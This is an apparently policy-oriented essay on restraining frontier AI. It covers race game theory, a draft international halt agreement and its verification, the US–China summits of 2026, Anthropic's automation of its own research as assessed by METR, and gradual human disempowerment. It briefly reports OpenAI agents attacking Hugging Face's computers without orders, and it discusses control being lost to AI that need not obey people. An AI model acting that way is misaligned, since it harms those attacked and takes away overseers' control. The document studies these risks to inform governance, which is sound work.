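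A few of these countries could do more to hold back frontier AI than most AI companies could. The Netherlands has ASML and Taiwan has TSMC, so either government could interrupt the supply of advanced chips, though this would badly damage its own economy and its relations with Washington. The other countries would get little protection from AI by refusing to use it. A government can keep AI out of its courts and hospitals and still suffer a cyberattack carried out with somebody else's model. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which twenty countries could each cool the Earth by spraying particles into the air. If nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead, the temperature falls in all twenty.

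## Holding back by agreement between rivals

A country that stays out of frontier AI still has to live with the AI its rivals build, so it is much better protected if they hold back too. The United States and China matter most, since nearly all frontier developers are there. Whether either would hold back depends on what each expects to gain and lose, which game theory can make precise. Many people assume that neither would, because each would do better by racing no matter what the other did.

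### The race as a game

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both testify against each other, each serves five. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves ten. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by one year if the other stays silent and by five years if the other testifies. Both therefore testify and serve five years, although both would have preferred that neither testify.

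The stag hunt, from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, is more hopeful. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if they expect the other to do so, and otherwise to chase a hare, since nobody can catch a stag alone. Hunting the stag together and chasing hares separately are both stable outcomes, and which one the hunters reach depends on what they expect of each other.

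Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence could be more like a stag hunt. In an example with two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if you build superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you, survival under your leadership is worth 1, survival under your rival's leadership is worth a, and survival under a shared order is worth b, where b is between a and 1. If you both rush, you each have an even chance of being first. The table gives the value of each outcome to you.

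| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9b | 0.4a |
| You rush | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2a |

If your rival rushes, rushing is better for you by 0.25 − 0.2a, which is positive for any a up to 1. If your rival holds back, holding back is better for you when 0.9b is greater than 0.5, which requires b above about 0.56.

Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.6 and your rival faces the same payoffs. Holding back together is worth 0.54 to each of you, compared with 0.5 for rushing alone and 0.29 for racing each other, so the game is a stag hunt. If b, the value of a shared order, falls to 0.5 and nothing else changes, holding back together is worth only 0.45. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and you would both rush and end up with 0.29.

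Carlsmith warns that people who assume rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma may bring about the race they expect. He doesn't claim to know the real payoffs.

### Trust, and belief in the danger

Even in a stag hunt, holding back makes sense only if you are fairly sure your rival will too. With a at 0.2 and b at 0.6, you gain 0.04 by holding back if your rival also holds back, but lose 0.21 if your rival rushes. You therefore need to be at least 84% sure that your rival will hold back.

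Inspections can lower that figure a lot. If they would reveal a secret project early enough for you to join the race on equal terms, your rival's cheating would leave you no worse off than if you had raced from the start. Holding back would then make sense even if you hardly trusted your rival. In practice a cheating rival would get some head start, so the trust you need depends on how quickly you would detect the cheating.

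Racing is even less attractive if each country's AI carries a separate danger. If both countries build and either failure would kill everyone, the chance of survival is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Joining the race is then worth 0.1 + 0.1a. If a is more than one third, this is less than the 0.4a from staying out. If b is also above 0.56, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

However, the example assumes very high risks. If rushing instead carries a 10% risk of extinction and going slowly carries none, then when a rival holds back, holding back too is the best reply only if b is above 0.9. Someone who thinks extinction is far worse than living under a rival would put both a and b close to 1, so b might exceed 0.9, but a leader who cares mostly about winning would rush.

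If one side doesn't believe in the risk at all, it values rushing alone at 1, which is more than b, and joining a race at the average of 1 and a, which is more than a. It therefore rushes whatever the other side does. It may not even want an agreement, because if b is halfway between a and 1, it values holding back together no more than racing, and it would have to wait longer for the technology. The side that believes in the risk then knows its rival will rush, and on the original numbers it should rush too. Inspections can't solve this problem, because it comes from a disagreement about the danger rather than from distrust. New evidence might persuade the side that doesn't believe in the risk, or other countries might put pressure on it.

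### A draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes an agreement for governments that come to believe in the danger. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

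The coalition would have to include nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

| What the rules cover | Rule | How governments would check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs are free. | Inspectors in data centers find out what the chips are doing |
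| Chips | Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site | Sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, surprise inspections, whistleblowers |
| Research | Nobody may work on more capable general AI or on ways around the monitoring | Interviews with researchers, whistleblowers, checks that permitted training uses only approved methods |

The limit of 10²⁴ operations is less than a hundredth of what the largest training runs used in 2025. It would prohibit training DeepSeek's R1 again, which took about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training a dangerous model needs, and because training methods improve every year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

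Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations, so the chip rule protects the ban on large runs quite well. But they would reach 10²² in 18 days, so somebody could easily carry out a smaller run without the required approval.

If inspectors found a forbidden project, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Export controls would keep chips and chipmaking machines from countries that refused to join. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. They might lift the restrictions once researchers had a several-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. Other conditions might include protection against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue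 development.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments don't yet have the will to do this, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make AI projects more visible. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report similarly recommends that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and institutions needed for a halt, without yet deciding to use it. This would keep a halt possible, and restraint gets harder the longer they wait. The *Summary* seems too optimistic in calling it uncontroversial that humanity should be able to halt a catastrophic technology, because a government that means to win the race has good reason to refuse monitoring that would help others stop it.

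### How anyone could check

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For AI, according to Patell and Guest (2026) in *Demonstrating Restraint*, inspectors have to check that the systems they know about are what their owners claim, and make sure there are no powerful systems they don't know about.

Nuclear arms control is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The START treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads. It counted them by assigning a number to each type of missile and bomber, because satellites could see silos and airfields but not warheads in storage. Inspectors also visited the bases. An AI agreement could likewise count chips and data centers, which are much easier to find than model files. A hundred thousand H100s need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which is difficult to hide.

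But inspectors can do good work at known sites and still miss a secret one. In the 1980s, Iraq accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency while it pursued a bomb, largely at sites the agency didn't visit. Inspectors learned how far the program had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Biological weapons are an even more worrying precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no effective way to verify compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program across many sites for years. Carlsmith compares this to the problem of checking for secret research into AI methods. American intelligence might find a new Chinese data center fairly easily, but it could hardly be sure that no state laboratory was testing new methods on chips the inspectors had missed.

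Better training methods could let a project using those chips catch up with a paused leader within a few years. If the training compute needed for a capability halves every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a project with 10% of the leader's chips would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues later estimated, those times would fall to 1.3 and 2.6 years. Catching up would take longer if the pause also slowed the search for better methods, which seems likely.

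Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous AI for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades. A few years might still be very useful, since he expects the first years of extra safety research to bring the most progress. But a few years wouldn't be enough if alignment is as difficult as Scher and colleagues fear.

Much of the technology for monitoring chips is also unproven. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to show whether someone is training a new model or running an old one. Until these exist, inspectors would need constant physical access. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that more flexible hardware controls might take several years to develop. The distinction between training and running a model is also not always clear, because during reinforcement learning a model makes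 many attempts at tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does.

An agreement that required inspectors to approve new models, as well as stop forbidden ones, could expose developers' secrets. An aviation regulator can examine a manufacturer's secrets without passing them to competitors, but Carlsmith sees no equally neutral body that could do this for the United States and China. If American developers had to explain their methods to prove a model safe, a secret Chinese project might soon use those methods. An agreement that allowed no new models would avoid this problem, but governments would probably be less willing to join it.

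### Objections to an international halt

Concentration of power is one of Carlsmith's greatest concerns. A national regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, but governments strong enough to enforce a global limit would probably want the technology for themselves. Under the MIRI draft, two governments would initially decide what everyone else could build. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone could control it.

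This is a good reply if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, people would live with the tracking for decades before it protected them from anything. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and having their powers expire unless governments renew them. Both would make abuse harder, though an expiry date would also make a long halt harder to maintain.

Critics also fear that democracies would lose their advantage over authoritarian states. In 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies secure a lead in AI, keep chips from their rivals, and then offer to share the benefits with countries that accepted their terms. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead as a cost of their plan. Carlsmith thinks an agreement could in theory freeze everyone in place, but in practice might well let the countries behind catch up. He complains that people worried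 about AI safety are often unwilling to admit this.

One answer is that a lead of about six months isn't worth much if nobody can control what the winner builds. That won't persuade someone who believes that American companies could control it and that Chinese rule would be nearly as bad as extinction. For such a person, *a* is close to 0, and if *b* is halfway between *a* and 1, holding back together is worth slightly less than rushing alone.

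Limits on AI could also lead to a sudden jump when they ended. Under the draft, chips would stay in monitored data centers, so a country that abandoned the agreement could start training new AI on them at once. A hundred thousand H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its capacity if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI. The research restrictions would make the jump smaller by slowing improvements in AI methods. Carlsmith would also have governments decide on each new stage separately, rather than end all restraint on a single date.

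The research restrictions may be the most disturbing part of the plan. Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on chips wouldn't last without it. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. The 16 chips that the plan lets anyone own could then train it in 18 days. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Without research restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which would be far more intrusive than watching the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do this research.

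Even so, Carlsmith thinks being highly confident of finding every secret project would take a frightening amount of surveillance. He is more hopeful about bans within one country, where governments already forbid some weapons research. An agreement could also lower its compute limit over time to account for better methods. For a pause of a few years, lowering the limit seems preferable to policing what scientists think about, though somebody would be more likely to cheat successfully.

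Finally, enforcement could start a war. Carlsmith mentions cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers as a possible last resort. Countries might build their data centers where others could easily destroy them, so that nobody would expect to gain by breaking the agreement. MIRI answers that racing is dangerous too, because rivals might sabotage or attack a country that seemed about to dominate them. This is true, but a threat to bomb Chinese or American data centers would be far riskier than a threat against a small state. An agreement between nuclear powers would have to depend mostly on both wanting to keep it.

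### How a leading country could reassure the others

Rivals can also make a race less dangerous without stopping it. Patell and Guest worry that if the United States got far ahead, another country might fear that America would use powerful AI to destroy it as an independent state, and might attack before that became possible. They use "restraint" to mean a strategy in which the United States convinces its adversaries that it would not use AI this way even if it could. It could keep building AI in the meantime.

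A promise alone is not very convincing, because an aggressive government would make the same promise. Scholars of international relations therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that a peaceful government would take and an aggressive one would not. Spending a lot of money in advance doesn't work well here, because an aggressive government would pay too. It has even more to gain from avoiding a war until it is strong enough to win. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but a country that dominated the world might no longer care what others thought of it.

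Patell and Guest find a refundable deposit more promising. The United States could hand over assets that it would get back if it kept its promise and lose if it didn't. The deposit would have to be worth more to an aggressive government than the domination it could gain by cheating. AI might also make the country so rich that a sum that looks enormous today would hardly matter. And the president who made the deposit might have left office by the time someone had to decide whether to forfeit it.

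The United States could instead try to make domination impossible, for example by training its AI systems to refuse to help with it, whoever asked. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and someone with the weights could remove the refusal. The model might also help design a successor that didn't refuse. Foreign governments would have trouble verifying such safeguards, especially if American companies wanted to protect their secrets.

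Patell and Guest conclude that the United States could hardly give complete reassurance to a country that was certain of American dominance and bad intentions. But real governments are likely to be unsure about both, so several modest measures together, such as regular diplomacy and legal limits on how officials may use AI, might be enough to keep them from starting a war.

Reassurance could also make it easier to agree to hold back, because governments that fear each other less can accept weaker inspections. In Carlsmith's game, if a country expects much better treatment from its rival, so that a rises from 0.2 to 0.8 while b stays halfway between a and 1, the confidence it needs in its rival before holding back falls from 84% to about 23%.

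### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials first met for formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks it discusses, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. They held no further official dialogue on AI for more than two years. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

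In September 2026, the dangers of AI became a major subject at the United Nations. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement*, a text from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, that Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face then asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Of these, only the declaration was an agreement between governments.

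Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the name it says both leaders agreed to use for AI. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange was due by November. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

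The incident channel could be useful even if the two countries keep racing. If AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other without orders, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim might mistake the malfunction for an act of war. But it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what the two governments would have to tell each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

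It is less certain what Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision made by AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention military AI. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, but doesn't say that Trump agreed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

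As of November 28, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Even if both leaders meant exactly what Bessent described, they agreed to limit one use of AI, not how powerful it becomes, so a commander could keep the promise and still use a stronger model every month.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Bessent also said that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead. The restrictions may slow China, but they also encourage it to make more of its own chips, which would give inspectors more factories to watch under any later agreement.

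Shortly before the Washington summit, *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) argued that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that narrower cooperation was possible. The results of both summits fit that forecast. The incident channel resembles the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with, but neither government has agreed to limit its training runs or let the other count its chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

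## What part people keep once AI does the research

Once AI does most of the research at an AI company, the people still involved can have a lot of control or very little. Similarly, Trump and Xi may have agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in military decisions made by AI, but an officer is involved whether they plan an attack, choose between plans that a model drew up, or have thirty seconds to cancel a strike.

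### Doing, directing and stopping

People can do a piece of work, direct it, or have the power to stop it. On a building project, the builders lay the bricks, the architect decides what they build, and the client can cancel the contract even without knowing how to draw a floor plan. So people can give up doing the work and still keep a lot of control over it.

| Role | In AI research | What people need to keep it |
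|---|---|---|
| Doing | Writing code, running experiments | Skills that still compare well with AI's |
| Directing | Choosing problems, deciding which results to trust | Enough understanding to reject a bad plan |
| Stopping | Canceling a training run, switching off the chips | Warning in time, a switch that works, and a bearable situation after they use it |

People can also keep a legal power after they have lost the practical ability to use it. The British monarch can still legally refuse a bill that Parliament has passed, but no monarch has done so since 1708, and doing so now would probably cause a constitutional crisis.

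Lack of information can have the same effect. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio power company failed, and the operators didn't realize it for more than an hour. Investigators later concluded that cutting off some customers could have contained the trouble. The operators had the authority and equipment to do that, but they didn't know they needed to, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

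### How much Anthropic has handed to Claude

Anthropic's staff already leave most of the hands-on work to AI, at least in engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, compared with a few percent before February 2025. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) puts the share at over 90% by September. One employee had written no code for about five months.

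Claude has also taken over part of the research. In one project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety question of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model performs better than its weak supervisor when trained on correct answers, and the score measured how much of that gap it could close with only the weak model's supervision. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

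Choosing what to do next is harder for AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. On another 127 moments when the human had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so a good researcher's judgment was still very valuable that spring.

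In September the company published three ways to track this shift in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*:

1. How much AI research and development AI itself performs.
2. How well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do.
3. How the company divides its computing power between different kinds of work.

In measuring AI's share of its research, Anthropic distinguishes work in which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads, which includes consequential decisions such as the direction of the research. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). That is a large share, given that AI-led research had barely begun two years earlier, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Claude made a quarter of the important decisions.

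The measure of oversight is more informative about whether people could stop the work. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one agent may pass dozens of tasks to others, so the person who gave the original instruction can easily lose track. Computing power is the easiest of the three measures to check from outside, and Anthropic suggests it could be important in any effort to slow development. All three would be more useful if other companies published them too, because a rival can't judge its own position from Anthropic's figures alone.

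### Why review comes under pressure

Code now arrives at Anthropic faster than people can review it. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast as people did, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose AI does 80% of a company's research work ten times as fast, and people do the other 20%, deciding and reviewing, at the same speed as before. The company then works about 3.6 times as fast, and it could never exceed five times even if AI did its share instantly. A rival that also handed half of the remaining human work to AI would work 5.3 times as fast. As AI improves, human judgment takes up a larger share of the total time, so companies in a race have more reason to cut it.

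Companies can respond by having AI do the review. Claude already reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the company's website. This review improves the code, but a person who approves whatever the AI approves no longer directs much. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

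### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best outside evidence on how much all this speeds up progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

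METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for overall progress were nearer 1.3 or 3.

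When METR included models from all developers, progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. Anthropic's speedup may look larger because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. If so, without AI's help, Anthropic's progress would have been roughly 1.2 times as fast as before.

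The assessment surprised people who had expected less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. He also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of the year. The extrapolation assumes that Claude learns to choose problems about as quickly as it learned to write code, which is possible but far from certain.

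Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. According to METR, Anthropic did this to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and state which ones depended on the missing material. It also warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers have to take that conclusion largely on trust, though it is probably the most important one for predicting what comes next.

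What the public knows about AI's role in research can depend on what a company chooses to publish. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research a lot, though less than twofold. In a private version that METR was allowed to read, Anthropic said it was plausible that the speed-up exceeded twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

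A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds that those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the review, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

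### Why institutions might stop serving people

People outside AI companies could lose control too, even if every AI did what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that small, ordinary steps could take away humanity's influence for good. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them.
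2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly every role, including management and government.
3. Competition rewards whoever makes the switch, so companies and states that would rather keep people come under pressure to replace them.
4. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them.
5. Losses in one area spread to others. For example, people who earn less have less money to support parties or newspapers that defend them.
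6. Eventually people can't reverse the change, and may not even be able to secure what they need to live.

The danger in this argument is that institutions stop depending on people, which is a different worry from society coming to depend on AI. Workers can strike because an employer needs their labor. A government that needs taxes has a reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and productive. Rulers also need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of machines given the same order would refuse only if somebody had built it to do so.

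Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the point about taxes, since their governments can fund themselves from oil. Several Gulf monarchies charge citizens little or no income tax and give them little say in government, but they also provide generous public services. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil in 1969. It already had strong institutions, which suggests that protections can outlast the conditions that produced them. But all these governments still need people to staff their ministries and armies, so they don't show what would happen if a government didn't need people for that work.

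*Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power, as *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out in a critique of this and a similar account. This is a real weakness, because people who are losing their jobs can still vote for some time and might use their votes to interrupt AI development. A slower change gives them more chances to do so, though it is also easier to get used to.

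### What could still protect people

People who find this too pessimistic can point to several protections that don't require anyone to have a job.

| Protection | How it would help | Whether it depends on people being needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Shares in AI companies, held directly or through a public fund, pay people who no longer work | Indirectly, since somebody has to enforce property rights |
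| Votes | An unemployed person's vote counts as much as anyone's | Indirectly, since those in power have to accept the result |
| Law | Rules require human approval for some decisions and let people appeal others | Indirectly, since courts need someone to carry out their rulings |
| AI that serves its users | Everyone gets a capable adviser, lawyer and negotiator | No, but it depends on who controls the AI and how much computing power it has |

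Retired people are good evidence that these protections can work. Most do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and receive pensions. Rich countries also care for people who have never been able to work. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and often have parents of retirement age. Nobody knows how a society would treat its members if almost none of them were needed for work.

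Property, votes and law all depend on the people who enforce them. If police officers and soldiers are still human, they may refuse to obey a government that cancels an election. If AI does their jobs, its developers would have to make it refuse unlawful orders from anyone, which they can't yet do reliably. It therefore makes sense to set up these protections while people are still needed and can bargain for them. A public fund that already owns a fifth of the AI industry would be easier to defend than one citizens first ask for after losing their jobs.

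AI that serves its users could make up for some of this by helping ordinary people understand a law or organize against it, but others would have much more AI. Mowshowitz quotes a rough guess by Peter Wildeford, who writes about AI policy, that AI companies run their own models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public uses. Loyal AI also wouldn't solve the problem of competition. An honest assistant might correctly advise each shopkeeper to let it set prices and choose suppliers, and after a few years hardly any shopkeeper would know how to do either.

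### The argument over handing over control

People might also hand decisions to AI on purpose. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard in October that much of the industry expects AI to take increasing control of companies and governments, an expectation he calls the silent consensus. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. If so, the consensus could be another self-fulfilling belief. Ball published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view and not OpenAI's.

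The argument became public a week later, when *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI once this is safe. They reason that if AI prevents disasters better than any person, it may be wrong to refuse. They compare it to self-driving cars, which people should prefer once statistics show that they are safer. Mills quoted Amodei saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". But he had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

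Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier in the month. Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that Axios stood by its report.

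Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favors letting it finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. On November 30, Altman and Brockman made a more concrete proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

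The executives' stated positions are closer than the argument made them seem. All sell AI that does more and more work by itself, and none publicly supports letting it rule. Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing a task is sensible, but it doesn't settle the most important cases. Setting interest rates, deciding who gets a liver transplant and choosing the next AI experiment are all tasks, and whoever does them also governs to some extent. It may be more useful to ask whether people could take a task back from AI.

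### An AI that runs the power grid

Delegation is revocable if the people who handed over a task can notice that something is wrong, take the task back, and live with the consequences. If any of these becomes impossible, the delegation is irrevocable in practice, even if a contract allows them to end it. People could easily give up self-driving cars while most adults can still drive, but not twenty years after the last driving test.

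A power grid is a harder case. Its operators have to balance supply and demand from second to second, and a bad mistake can black out a region. If an AI did this better than any remaining staff could, it would be cruel to insist on human control for its own sake, because blackouts kill people who depend on medical equipment or heating. But if the grid company lays off its operators, it can no longer switch off the AI without causing a blackout.

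The arrangement stays revocable as long as the staff can run the grid safely, even if they run it badly, for example with more spare power plants and planned cuts for some customers. They need practice to do that. If the AI prevented 100 deaths a year compared with human operators, having the staff run the grid for one week each year would lead to about two more deaths a year. If suddenly losing the AI would kill 10,000 people without trained staff and nobody with them, the practice would on average save more lives than it took as long as the chance of such a loss was above about 1 in 5,000 a year. Simulators and practice in mild weather would reduce the number of deaths from practice.

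This might not work forever. After some years, the AI could be coordinating millions of batteries and cars in ways no human team could follow, and the spare plants might have closed because they seemed wasteful. Only another AI could then take over. A backup from a different company would protect people against a fault in one system, but they would still need AI to run the grid. This dependence would result from a series of reasonable savings without anyone choosing it, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear, unless a regulator required the company to prove every year that people could still run the grid.

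Letting AI govern would be even harder to undo, because undoing it would require the powers people had given away. If an AI commanded the police and ran the courts, a vote to remove it would take effect only if the AI obeyed.

AI research is easier to stop than a power grid because canceling a training run doesn't cut off a service that people depend on. The people who cancel it don't need to understand the research or be able to do it themselves. They could therefore still stop the research after AI has taken over both doing and directing it, provided that the AI can't resist and that they learn in time that they should. Governments and voters who might want to stop research at Anthropic would have to decide without the redacted evidence.

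## How public understanding could change the outcome

Voters can't judge evidence that a company has redacted, but they don't need to follow AI research in detail to influence it. Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, yet they vote governments out over inflation. Campaigners often hope that governments will restrain AI once the public understands it. That hope combines five things that surveys measure separately:

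1. Awareness, meaning whether people have heard of AI
2. Factual knowledge of how it works and what it can do
3. Concern about its effects
4. Policy preference, meaning what people want companies and governments to do
5. Priority, meaning how much the issue counts when they vote

Each can change while the others stay the same, so a campaign can succeed at one and get no further.

### What Americans know and how they feel

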